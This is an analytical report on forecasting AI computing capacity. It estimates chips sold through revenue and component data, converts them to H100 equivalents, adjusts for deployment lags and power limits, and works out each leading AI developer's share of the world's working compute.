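The other way to count chips is to divide a chipmaker's revenue by its average chip price. This works best for Nvidia, which reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's comments to investors to split that revenue between chip types, then divides each part by a price range based on press reports and analysts' estimates. For the H100 and H200, the range was $27,000–35,000 in 2023 and $22,000–30,000 in 2025.

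The result is sensitive to price. Epoch attributes about $126 billion of revenue up to October 2025 to the H100 and H200, which means 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000. Epoch's model can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said the company had sold 4 million of these chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by then. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its H100 and H200 figure is slightly too high and its Blackwell figure is about 15% too low, so the errors partly cancel and the total is within 3% of Huang's. If each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100e, the model's total computing power is about 7% too low.

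Counts for other companies are less reliable. Google does not sell most of its TPUs, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom for them by adding a profit margin to an estimate of production cost. Epoch has made large revisions to such estimates. In January 2026, it changed its assumptions about which TPUs Google was buying, which raised its estimate of their total computing power by 36% but the number of chips by only 5%. Two months later, it used new disclosures from Amazon to cut its estimate for Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million.

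For chips already sold, revenue is usually the better starting point, since it avoids assumptions about die yields and package sizes. Revenue can't show how many chips factories will be able to make next year, so a forecast needs the component figures. Epoch AI's estimates of component use start from its revenue-based chip counts, so an error in those counts affects both methods, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than it might seem. Outside estimates provide a better check. JP Morgan estimates that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, close to Epoch's 187,000. It estimates that Broadcom used 70,000 wafers in 2024 and 96,000 in 2025, mostly for TPUs, while Epoch's estimates for TPUs alone are 51,000 and 81,000.

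### Manufacturing lags and unsold chips

A chip sold in April contains parts made in the winter. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about 10 weeks before the sale (plausible range 8–14) and that packaging starts about eight weeks before it (6–10). An earlier version of its model used 16 weeks for logic.

These lags matter because output is growing fast. If the computing power of chips sold grows 2.5× a year, it grows about 15% in eight weeks. A forecaster who treats the chips packaged in a quarter as the chips sold in that quarter will overstate sales by roughly that much.

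Chips can also sit in inventory for much longer. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers once the US government allowed the exports. At 27 working packages per wafer, those chips took about 26,000 CoWoS wafers, or 4% of the 2025 supply. An estimate based on components includes them, but one based on revenue does not. Nvidia also wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s after the US restricted their export in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the write-off covered 600,000–700,000 chips.

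Companies record inventory at what it cost to make. Epoch puts the production cost of an H200 at $3,480, while the chip sells for around $25,000, so dividing the recorded value of inventory by the selling price would miss about six out of every seven chips.

### Which input was scarcest

*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the first major shortage in its data was in packaging, from late 2024 to early 2025. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 98% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then added capacity quickly, and the four companies' share fell to 83–86% for the rest of 2025.

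Memory became the tightest input later in 2025. The same four companies used about two-thirds of the world's HBM in 2024 and 97% in the fourth quarter of 2025. New chips carried much more memory than the ones they replaced. US export controls also cut off Chinese buyers, who had stockpiled HBM before the rules took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027.

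Logic wafers looked plentiful in comparison. The four companies used about 10% of the world's advanced logic capacity in 2025. Factories were busy, but most of their output went into phones, PCs and other products, so AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding those customers. At the time, it was reasonable to expect that wafers would not limit AI chip production.

That changed in 2026. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that TSMC's 3 nm capacity had become one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest, followed by memory, while the CoWoS constraint was easing. The problem was not visible in the 10% figure because that figure combined the 5 nm and 3 nm processes. Nvidia was moving from 5 nm to 3 nm with Rubin, and Google and Amazon were moving to 3 nm too. SemiAnalysis estimated that AI would take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026, including the CPUs and networking chips that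 AI servers need, and 86% in 2027.

TSMC cannot expand quickly because it has to build new factory space before it can install more machines. AI companies can still take some wafers from phone makers. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a quarter of the 437,000 3 nm wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 would make about 700,000 more Rubin chips, or roughly six per wafer. Those chips would still need memory and packaging. If AI does take 86% of 3 nm output in 2027, few other customers will be left to outbid.

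Reports from later in 2026 agree that supply is tight but differ on which input is tightest. TechSoda says the main constraint has moved from packaging to HBM, and cites a TrendForce projection that the CoWoS shortfall will shrink from about 20% to 10% over the year. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that all three were still in short supply. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put the wait for packaging equipment at eight months, which suggests little spare capacity.

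The disagreement is partly about cause and effect. According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC plans its CoWoS capacity around the number of 3 nm wafers it expects to have, since packaging is useless without processors. CoWoS capacity can therefore look like the limit in a spreadsheet even though TSMC set it to match the expected wafer supply. For 2027, a forecaster should probably start from 3 nm wafers and HBM and use CoWoS as a check.

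TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, a Korean report on the October earnings call. According to 张, TSMC's second Arizona factory is due to start production in the third quarter of 2027, and an extra 3 nm factory in Taiwan in the first half of 2028. Neither factory will add much to the number of chips sold in 2027.

Chip supply may not be the only limit. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in September that the company could "ship significantly more" but wondered whether customers could deploy the chips on time (Millward 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*).

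### Measured growth and the error factor

Epoch AI measured in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter had grown by about 2.5× a year since 2024, which means it doubles every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly 6× a year, when Nvidia was introducing the H100. Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant. It may only reflect a gap between chip generations, as Nvidia had not reported any revenue from Rubin by the end of July 2026.

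The component figures give a similar growth rate. CoWoS output in 2026 should be 1.6× to 1.9× its 2025 level, depending on which year-end estimate is right. Switching from H200s to B300s raises the computing power per wafer by about 1.4×. Multiplying the two gives growth of 2.2× to 2.6×. This is only a rough check, because the switch to Blackwell was already well under way in 2025, but it suggests neither method is badly wrong.

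Even the number of chips already sold is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates an error factor of about 1.5. The world total should be more accurate, because errors for different chips partly cancel and Nvidia's numbers, the largest, are also the best documented. A factor of 1.2 seems fair for the total.

Forecasting one year ahead adds uncertainty about the number of wafers and the computing power per wafer. The two estimates of CoWoS output in 2026 differ by a factor of 1.2. A similar allowance for computing power per wafer would cover ordinary surprises in yield, the mix of chips and the timing of a new generation. If the three errors are independent, they combine to an error factor of about **1.4 for chip output one year ahead**, measured in H100e.

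Over longer periods, most of the uncertainty comes from the growth rate. AsiaAI.FYI reports that TSMC plans to raise CoWoS capacity from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028, or about 1.4× a year. If computing power per wafer also grows 1.4× a year, the total computing power produced doubles each year. Three years of doubling multiplies it by 8, while three years at the measured 2.5× multiplies it by almost 16. Both forecasts are defensible, and they differ by a factor of two even before allowing for a fall in demand or an unexpected shortage. A reasonable error factor is about 2.5 for three years ahead and about 4 for five.

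## From chips sold to computing power in service

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with a combined peak rate equal to that of about 20 million H100s, but only 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents (H100e) were probably running in data centres, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Forecasters of training runs need the smaller figure because only chips in service can train models. To estimate it, they have to convert very different chips to H100e and then estimate how many are in service.

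### Adding up unlike chips

Epoch AI calculates a chip's H100e by dividing its peak rate in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. A GB200, the version of Nvidia's B200 that comes in servers with Nvidia's own CPUs, counts as 2.53 H100e in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Amazon's Trainium2 has a peak of 1,299 trillion FLOP/s, so it counts as 0.66.

Using 16-bit rates instead changes almost nothing, because most chips run at about half the speed when the numbers are twice as long. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory, gives different ratios. It is 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s) for the H100, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, and 8 TB/s for the B200, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. Amazon's specifications for the Trainium2 give 2.9 TB/s and a 16-bit rate of 667 trillion FLOP/s.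 With the H100 as 1, the chips compare like this:

| | By 8-bit rate | By 16-bit rate | By memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GB200 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 2.39 |
| Trainium2 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 100,000 of each | 420,000 | 420,000 | 430,000 |

Comparing chips by memory bandwidth hardly changes the total for the mixed fleet, because the GB200s count for less and the Trainium2s count for more by about the same amount. The choice of measure matters more for a fleet with only one kind of chip. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, which Epoch counts as 470,000 H100e. By memory bandwidth, they would equal about 610,000 H100s.

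Counting in 4-bit arithmetic makes a bigger difference, because Blackwell chips have circuits for it and the H100 does not. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that if no chips were exported or smuggled to China, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China, depending on whether the calculation used Blackwell's 4-bit or 8-bit rate.

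Mixing number formats when converting to H100 equivalents (H100e) causes a twofold error. A cluster of 100,000 GB200s has a peak of 5.0e20 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. Dividing that by the H100's 8-bit rate gives the correct answer of 253,000 H100e, while dividing it by the H100's 16-bit rate of 9.89e14 FLOP/s gives 506,000.

The same mistake can happen in reverse when a forecaster converts H100e back into FLOP/s. H100e is defined using 8-bit rates, but a training run measured in H100e may not use 8-bit arithmetic. The peak rate per H100e is 1.979e15 FLOP/s for an 8-bit run and 9.89e14 for a 16-bit one. Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers, so a forecaster who keeps the 16-bit peak may underestimate them by half. The utilization figure has to be a fraction of the same peak.

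Specification sheets cause errors of the same size. Alpha One Index's *AI Data Center GPU Specifications* lists the B200 at 9,000 trillion FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic and the H100 at 1,979 trillion. The B200 figure appears to include the doubling in speed available when the data has regular patterns of zeros, while the H100 figure does not. Dividing one by the other gives 4.5 H100s per B200, but the ratio on a consistent basis is about 2.3.

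The word "chip" can be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200s, but in Epoch AI's experience, industry sources that mention 50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips usually mean 50,000 B200s. Huang's slide showed that Nvidia had sold 6 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, but Epoch AI worked out from the small print that he had counted each of the two dies in a package as a GPU, so the number of chips was 3 million.

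### Where H100e stops working

H100e measures arithmetic, but some kinds of work depend more on how fast chips can read memory. A model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read the model's parameters from memory, so they can spend much of their time waiting for data. Pretraining processes many tokens together, so the chips do far more arithmetic each time they read the parameters.

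According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks using tools, grew 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×. Epoch published the comparison in November 2026, shortly after introducing an index of inference performance based on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. A forecast that used H100e to predict how much agentic work the world's chips could do would have been too low by a factor of 1.8 after one year. Growth in memory bandwidth is probably part of the reason, since Epoch estimates that the total bandwidth shipped with AI chips has grown 4.0–4.5× a year.

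H100e is still a reasonable unit for pretraining. It is less reliable for reinforcement learning, which involves generating a lot of text, so two clusters with the same H100e could take quite different times to finish the same run.

### The deployment lag

Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom record a sale when they deliver the hardware, sometimes to a company that builds servers rather than to the owner of a data centre. Workers then have to assemble, transport and install the servers. This deployment lag adds to the weeks of manufacturing between packaging and sale. Epoch AI assumes in its models that the lag lasts between half a quarter and two quarters, with a median of one.

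There isn't much evidence for that range. The best comes from CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia chips, which disclosed in May 2025 that it took about three months to install hardware and start earning money from it. By late 2025, it had reduced this to weeks. CoreWeave specialises in getting AI chips running, so other companies may be slower.

If all chips take the same time to go into service, the chips working today are the ones that had been sold by one lag ago. When the total stock grows by the same factor each year, this means

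**working share = growth rate^(−lag)**

where the growth rate is the factor by which the stock of chips sold grows in a year, and the lag is in years. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, so a lag of one quarter gives 3^(−0.25), or 76%, and a lag of two quarters gives 58%. Epoch's estimates of 16 million and 12 million working H100e are 80% and 60% of the 20 million sold. They are slightly higher because Epoch looked up how many chips had been sold by the earlier date instead of assuming constant growth.

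| Annual growth of the stock | Half a quarter | One quarter | Two quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 98% | 96% | 91% |
| 2× | 92% | 84% | 71% |
| 2.5× | 89% | 80% | 63% |
| 3× | 87% | 76% | 58% |

If the stock of chips sold grows 3× a year, a six-month delay between sale and use means that over 40% of all the chips ever sold are not yet in service, because so many were sold recently. A forecaster could almost ignore the same delay if the stock grew only 1.2× a year.

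The calculation should use the growth rate of the total stock, which Epoch AI puts at about 3.3× a year since 2022. Quarterly sales have grown more slowly, at about 2.5× a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the stock will also fall towards 2.5× as the surge of 2023 becomes a smaller part of the total. A forecast for 2027 should therefore use a rate closer to 2.5×, which puts about 80% of the stock in service, assuming a one-quarter lag.

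The formula understates the working share when some chips wait much longer than others. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, two-thirds of chips spend a year in storage and the rest go into service almost immediately. If the stock triples each year, the chips in service are a third of today's stock plus two-thirds of last year's, or 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 56% of today's stock. Applying the typical lag of one year to every chip would give 33%.

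The lag also changes from year to year. In early 2025, many companies waited months to use their GB200 servers because the racks overheated, so the working share was unusually low in the first half of that year. Epoch knew of no comparable problem with the GB300 that followed. Nvidia's Rubin chips could have similar trouble in 2027.

Some sales estimates may already allow for the lag. Amazon said in February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean that Amazon had received them or that they were running. If they were running, applying a lag would count the delay twice. This hardly matters for the world total, since 1.4 million Trainium2 chips are equivalent to only about 0.9 million H100e.

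### Chips without power, failures and retirement

Some chips are installed late because the data centre isn't ready. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a late 2025 podcast interview that the company had chips in inventory that it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, also describes chips sitting in warehouses when the grid cannot supply enough power, but neither source gives the number of chips affected.

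Strong sales are some evidence that few chips are stuck in this way. Epoch AI argues that buyers who can't install their chips will eventually stop ordering more, so continued sales growth suggests that deployment was going reasonably well until recently. It adds that buyers may stockpile chips for a while to secure their supply. The argument is therefore more useful for checking the stock at the end of 2025 than for forecasting, because a new power shortage would not affect sales immediately.

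Epoch AI also does not subtract chips that have been retired or have failed for good from its total of chips sold. It estimates that AI chips typically last three to six years. If this total has grown 3.3× a year, chips sold more than three years ago make up 1/3.3³ of it, or just under 3%, so retiring all of them would barely change the answer. Retirement could matter much more in a long forecast. If growth slowed to 1.4× a year and stayed there, chips over three years old would make up 36% of everything sold.

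Chips usually stop being used for the largest models before they wear out. In a March 2025 analysis, Epoch found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The H100 came out in 2022, so by that measure it is now reaching the end of its use in the largest runs, although most H100s are probably still in service.

A forecaster should not reduce the number of chips in service to account for temporary failures and other downtime. Epoch AI reports that AI data centres typically use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. Lost time already lowers the utilization measured over a whole run, so subtracting it here would count it twice.

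### A cross-check from electricity

A data centre's power capacity gives another estimate of how many chips are working there. This estimate avoids the deployment lag, provided the capacity figure covers only the buildings in service.

The calculation needs the watts per chip, including all the equipment the chip depends on. An H100 uses up to 700 watts itself and 1,275 watts with its share of the server. Network switches and other computing equipment add another 14%, bringing its IT power to 1,453 watts. To account for cooling, lighting and electrical losses, Epoch AI usually multiplies IT power by 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and by 1.4 for others, so an H100 needs between 1,740 and 2,030 watts of facility power.

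A GB200 needs 2,090 watts of IT power. If a company says it has 1,000 megawatts (MW) in service, and all of its chips are GB200s:

1,000 MW ÷ 2,090 W ≈ 478,000 chips ≈ 1.21 million H100e

That assumes the company means IT power. If it means facility power, dividing by a multiplier of 1.4 leaves 714 MW for computing equipment, enough for only 0.86 million H100e. Companies often don't specify which they mean. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that OpenAI's disclosed gigawatts refer to IT power.

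The type of chip matters about as much. In Epoch's data, the New Carlisle campus has 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100e, while SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100e. Colossus 2 gets about 1.5 times as much computing power from each megawatt because its Nvidia chips are newer than New Carlisle's Trainium2s.

When a company publishes no power figure, Epoch estimates one from construction permits and satellite images of cooling equipment. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Epoch expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. This is equivalent to being within a factor of about 1.5 90% of the time, and it doesn't include uncertainty about the chips inside.

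The same method can roughly check the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, an earlier count, found that just over 15 million H100e would draw more than 10 GW for the chips alone, or roughly 670 watts per H100e. Servers and networks raise this by a factor of 1.74, and the rest of the facility by a further factor of 1.2 to 1.4, to 1,400–1,600 watts. The 16 million H100e thought to be working at the end of 2025 would therefore need 22–26 GW.

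Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* put the capacity of AI data centres at about 30 GW at the start of 2026. If that means facility power, it could run 18–22 million H100e, close to the total sold by then. The lag from sale to service may be shorter than a quarter, or some buildings may have had power before their chips arrived, but the figures are too rough to tell.

Adding up individual data centres doesn't provide an independent check on the world total. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database have 15.1 GW of IT power, and Epoch estimates that they contain 46% of the world's working AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 30–79%. But Epoch calculates that percentage from its chip sales data, so dividing the database's computing power by 46% would only produce another estimate based on chip sales.

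### The error factor

Epoch AI's estimate for Google shows how much uncertainty the lag adds. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch's median estimate of the share in operation was 0.69, with a 90% interval of 0.55 to 0.87, which is an error factor of about 1.26. For Meta, whose fleet was growing more slowly, the interval was 0.62 to 0.90 and the error factor was 1.2.

The factor of 1.26 is a reasonable allowance for the world as a whole, but the total number of chips sold was also uncertain by a factor of about 1.2 at the end of 2025. If the two errors are independent, they combine to a factor of about 1.34, which puts the working stock between 12 million and 21 million H100e, with a median of 16 million.

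The allowance does not cover a serious power shortage. If the stock were growing 2.5× a year and the typical lag rose to a full year, only 40% of the chips sold would be in service. A forecaster who expects such a shortage should lower the median instead of just widening the range.

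## How much of the world's capacity one developer has

About 16 million H100e were working at the end of 2025. OpenAI, which probably had the most of any AI developer, used about 1.7 million of them, or 11%. This share is hard to measure because the companies that own most of the chips often aren't the ones using them, and hard to forecast because it has been rising.

### Owning chips and using them

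Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little computing power and rent it from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) therefore counts the chips each developer has available, whoever owns them.

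Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI labs use. Google rents many of its chips to other companies, including Anthropic. Meta uses a large share of its chips for the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and it isn't obvious whether to count the chips they use as part of the developer's fleet. Microsoft's may add up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI leaves them out because OpenAI doesn't pay for them, but includes the equivalent chips for Anthropic (roughly 10% of its total) because Anthropic does pay for them. For a forecast of training runs, it makes more sense to leave them out in both cases, since the developer may not be able to use those chips for training.

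Epoch AI published these estimates for December 2025. The last two columns follow from its figures and a world total of 16 million:

| Developer | H100e in use | 90% interval | Error factor | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74M | 1.25–2.19M | 1.3 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58M | 1.01–2.55M | 1.6 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19M | 0.84–1.72M | 1.4 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00M | 0.61–1.64M | 1.6 | 6% |
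| SpaceXAI | 0.62M | 0.55–0.70M | 1.1 | 4% |

The five developers together have 38% of the world's working capacity. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI and now part of SpaceX, has the narrowest interval because nearly all its chips were in two data centres whose contents the company has described in detail.

### OpenAI, from gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its capacity over time. Its year-end figures were 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and 1.9 GW for 2025. Converting gigawatts into chips requires knowing which chips OpenAI was renting, so Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI keeps rented chips for several years and that the chips it adds each year match Nvidia's sales mix for that year, after a short deployment lag.

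Epoch adjusts the 1.9 GW slightly, to 1,950 MW, for possible errors in the disclosure. By the end of 2025, its model has about 1.48 Hopper chips in the fleet for every Blackwell chip. With their share of the servers and network, a Hopper chip needs 1,453 watts and a Blackwell chip 2,090:

- 1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090 ≈ 4,240 watts
- 1.48 × 1 + 2.53 ≈ 4.0 H100e
- 4.0 H100e ÷ 4,240 watts ≈ 945 H100e per MW
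- 1,950 MW × 945 ≈ 1.84 million H100e

Epoch's full model also includes OpenAI's older A100s, which do less computation per watt, and gives 1.74 million.

The main risk is that OpenAI's gigawatt figures include cooling and other overheads, which would reduce the estimate to a little over 1 million. The deployment lag also matters, because a longer lag means fewer of the chips added in 2025 were Blackwells.

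Epoch checked the result against reports that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew smoothly, it reached a rate of about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. Epoch's spending model uses rental prices to convert that rate into an estimate of 1.64 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The central estimate corresponds to a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour.

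The agreement is good evidence because one estimate is based on power and the other on spending. The estimates agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending model gives 506,000 H100e and the power model gives 384,000. Epoch prefers the power model because OpenAI disclosed its capacity at each year-end, whereas annual spending has to be converted into a rate on a particular day.

The estimate for Anthropic also starts from power, but the figure of 1.4 GW comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. If Anthropic's fleet were also 42% of OpenAI's, it would have about 700,000 H100e. This is probably too low, since Epoch thinks Anthropic was using 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Amazon's Trainium chips alone, and Anthropic also rented TPUs and Nvidia chips.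 Anthropic may have spent less relative to its capacity because it paid less per chip or added much of that capacity late in the year.

### Google DeepMind, from Google's fleet

Google has not disclosed DeepMind's capacity, so Epoch starts from all the chips Google owns and estimates how many DeepMind uses.

Google's TPUs come to 3.73 million H100e. To estimate Google's Nvidia chips, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half between companies using analysts' estimates, which it checks against each company's capital spending. Google accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, and its Nvidia chips add up to 1.23 million H100e. Google's total is about 5 million H100e, of which 3.42 million were probably working.

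Epoch AI then splits the working fleet in two. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine-learning capacity went to Google Cloud in 2025. DeepMind's models use some of that half, because Google Cloud sells access to Gemini, and they use part of the other half too:

- Cloud: 50% × 35% = 17.5%
- everything else: 50% × 57% = 28.5%
- 3.42 million × 46% ≈ 1.58 million H100e

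The 35% and 57% are guesses. Epoch reasons that Google sells less AI to businesses than OpenAI or Anthropic does, and that Anthropic probably used under 1 million H100e to serve all its customers. So Gemini's business customers probably needed less than half of the roughly 2 million H100e in Google Cloud. Epoch's range for the cloud guess is 20–61%.

For the rest of Google, the evidence is mostly financial. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 under a heading that mainly covers shared AI research. Epoch estimates that a TPU costs Google less than $1 per H100e-hour, so if half of this spending went on computing, it would pay for about 1 million H100e. But nobody outside Google knows the actual share. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training and research used 40% of all Google's capacity. That would be 80% of the half outside Google Cloud, before counting Gemini's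 consumer users, and would leave little for search, advertising and maps. Epoch's range for this share is 40–81%, so 80% is near the top.

These guesses explain why DeepMind's interval is much wider than OpenAI's. Google's working fleet has an error factor of 1.32, the same as OpenAI's. DeepMind's share of that fleet is estimated at 32–67%, an error factor of 1.45, and combining the two gives 1.59. Better counts of Google's chips would therefore narrow DeepMind's interval less than a disclosure of how Google divides them.

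The estimate for Meta has the same weakness. About 1.72 million H100e of its own chips were working, and Epoch assumes that Meta's AI lab used 52% of them, with a range of 33–81%. Part of the evidence is an offhand podcast remark that recommendation systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs.

### What share to use

OpenAI's share is 11% if 16 million H100e were working and 14.5% if only 12 million were. Epoch AI gives 10–15%.

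That is near the bottom of the 10–40% range that Epoch assumed in 2024, and far below the central value in Epoch's appendix, which was 33% of Google's whole fleet. Dean's forecast rose from 5% to 15–20% over three years and was 9% for the model in training at the end of 2025, which was slightly low but much closer.

A forecast of the largest run depends on the largest developer's share, which may be higher than OpenAI's. There is a good chance that DeepMind had more capacity, and the largest of several uncertain numbers tends to be higher than the best estimate for any one of them. If the estimates for the four largest developers are independent and lognormal, the median for the biggest fleet is about 1.9 million H100e, or 12% of the world total.

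### How long the share can rise

OpenAI's computing power grew about 17× in two years, or roughly 4× a year, because its electrical capacity tripled each year and newer chips performed more computation per watt. The growth in electrical capacity for 2024 is uncertain because OpenAI rounded its figures to the nearest 0.1 GW, so a reported rise from 0.2 to 0.6 GW could be anything from 2.2× to 4.3×. The range for 2025 is narrower, at 2.8× to 3.5×.

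The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. A developer growing 4× a year in a world growing 3× increases its share by a third each year. The time until it reaches some ceiling is

**years = log(ceiling ÷ share today) ÷ log(developer's growth ÷ world's growth)**

Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI and Anthropic together, starting from a combined share of 20%. They would reach about 80% in five years. The result depends heavily on the gap between the growth rates:

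| Developers' growth | World growth | Share doubles in | 20% to 50% | 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 years | 3.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 4× | 2.5× | 1.5 years | 1.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 3× | 2.5× | 3.8 years | 5.0 years | 7.6 years |

In November 2026, Epoch AI measured world growth of 2.6× for the latest year, so 2.5× is now the more realistic assumption. If the two companies kept growing 4× a year, they would have half the world's capacity before the end of 2027.

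Nobody knows how much of the world's capacity one developer could get. Patel (2026), the founder of SemiAnalysis, argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that the two companies will outbid everyone else because they earn more from each chip. Patel says Anthropic's revenue has gone as high as $50 million per megawatt, while the computing costs $10–15 million. But long-term contracts already cover much of the world's capacity, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft need chips for their own AI products. Anthropic warned in the October 2026 prospectus for its stock-market listing that these suppliers could put their own needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

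Patel's own numbers don't quite give OpenAI and Anthropic "most" of the world's AI computing power by 2028. Patel estimates that the two companies are taking about a third of the capacity coming online in 2026. 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a Chinese summary of the interview, gives additions of 30, 50 and 70 GW in 2026, 2027 and 2028, with the two companies taking half of new capacity by the end of 2027. If they start with 18% of 30 GW, take a third of the 2026 additions and then take half of everything added in 2027 and 2028, they end up with about 75 GW out of 180, or 42%. Newer chips do more per watt, so recent additions count for more, but two companies that start with less than half of the total computing power and never take more than half of what is added can't end up with more than half. Patel's conclusion therefore requires them to take well over half of the additions in 2028.

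When a developer's share of the world's capacity stops rising, its fleet can grow only as fast as the world's. If the part of the fleet used for one run, the utilization and the length of the run stay the same, growth in the largest run falls from 4× a year to about 2.5×. Over three years, the largest run grows by a factor of 64 at the faster rate and about 16 at the slower one, so a forecast that misses the change will be too high by a factor of four. If the world's capacity grows 3× a year and the developer's grows 4×, a forecast that holds the share fixed will be too low by a factor of 2.4 after three years.

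Once one developer's share of the world's capacity stops rising, faster chip production could in principle keep training runs growing 4× a year. Epoch AI calculates that this would require the world's capital spending on AI to more than double every year, even with chips getting cheaper. Doubling every year from about $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of the world's current output. Epoch thinks this would be possible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

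### What happened in 2026

Renting existing chips can also change a developer's share. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 alone equals almost a quarter of the fleet Anthropic had five months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the deal left SpaceXAI with about 1.1 million of SpaceX's 1.4 million H100e.

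Anthropic could lose this capacity almost as quickly. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that either side can end one of the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice from January 2027, and the other from March 2027 on the same notice. The two agreements cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

Prices have changed enough to make spending a poor guide to fleet size in 2026. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October. If these are Blackwells, as Epoch presumes, the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, compared with the $1.70 implied by OpenAI's spending in 2025. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. That would pay for 2.7 million H100e at $1.70 an hour but only 1 million at $4.50, fewer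 than Anthropic already had at the end of 2025. Most of its fleet must therefore cost less than the SpaceX price, but the average price is unknown.

Power forecasts are more useful here. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5–6 GW by the end of the year. That is about three times OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 and four times Anthropic's. Epoch AI also found that Anthropic's spending has been growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Anthropic may therefore soon have the largest fleet, if it doesn't already, so it is safer to forecast the leading developer's share than OpenAI's.

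The large build-outs planned for after 2026 don't clearly imply that one developer will have a larger share of the world's capacity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that a single campus will have 5.1 million H100e in late 2028, three times what OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. If the world's working capacity grows 2.5× a year, it will reach 250 million H100e by then, and the campus will have 2% of that total.

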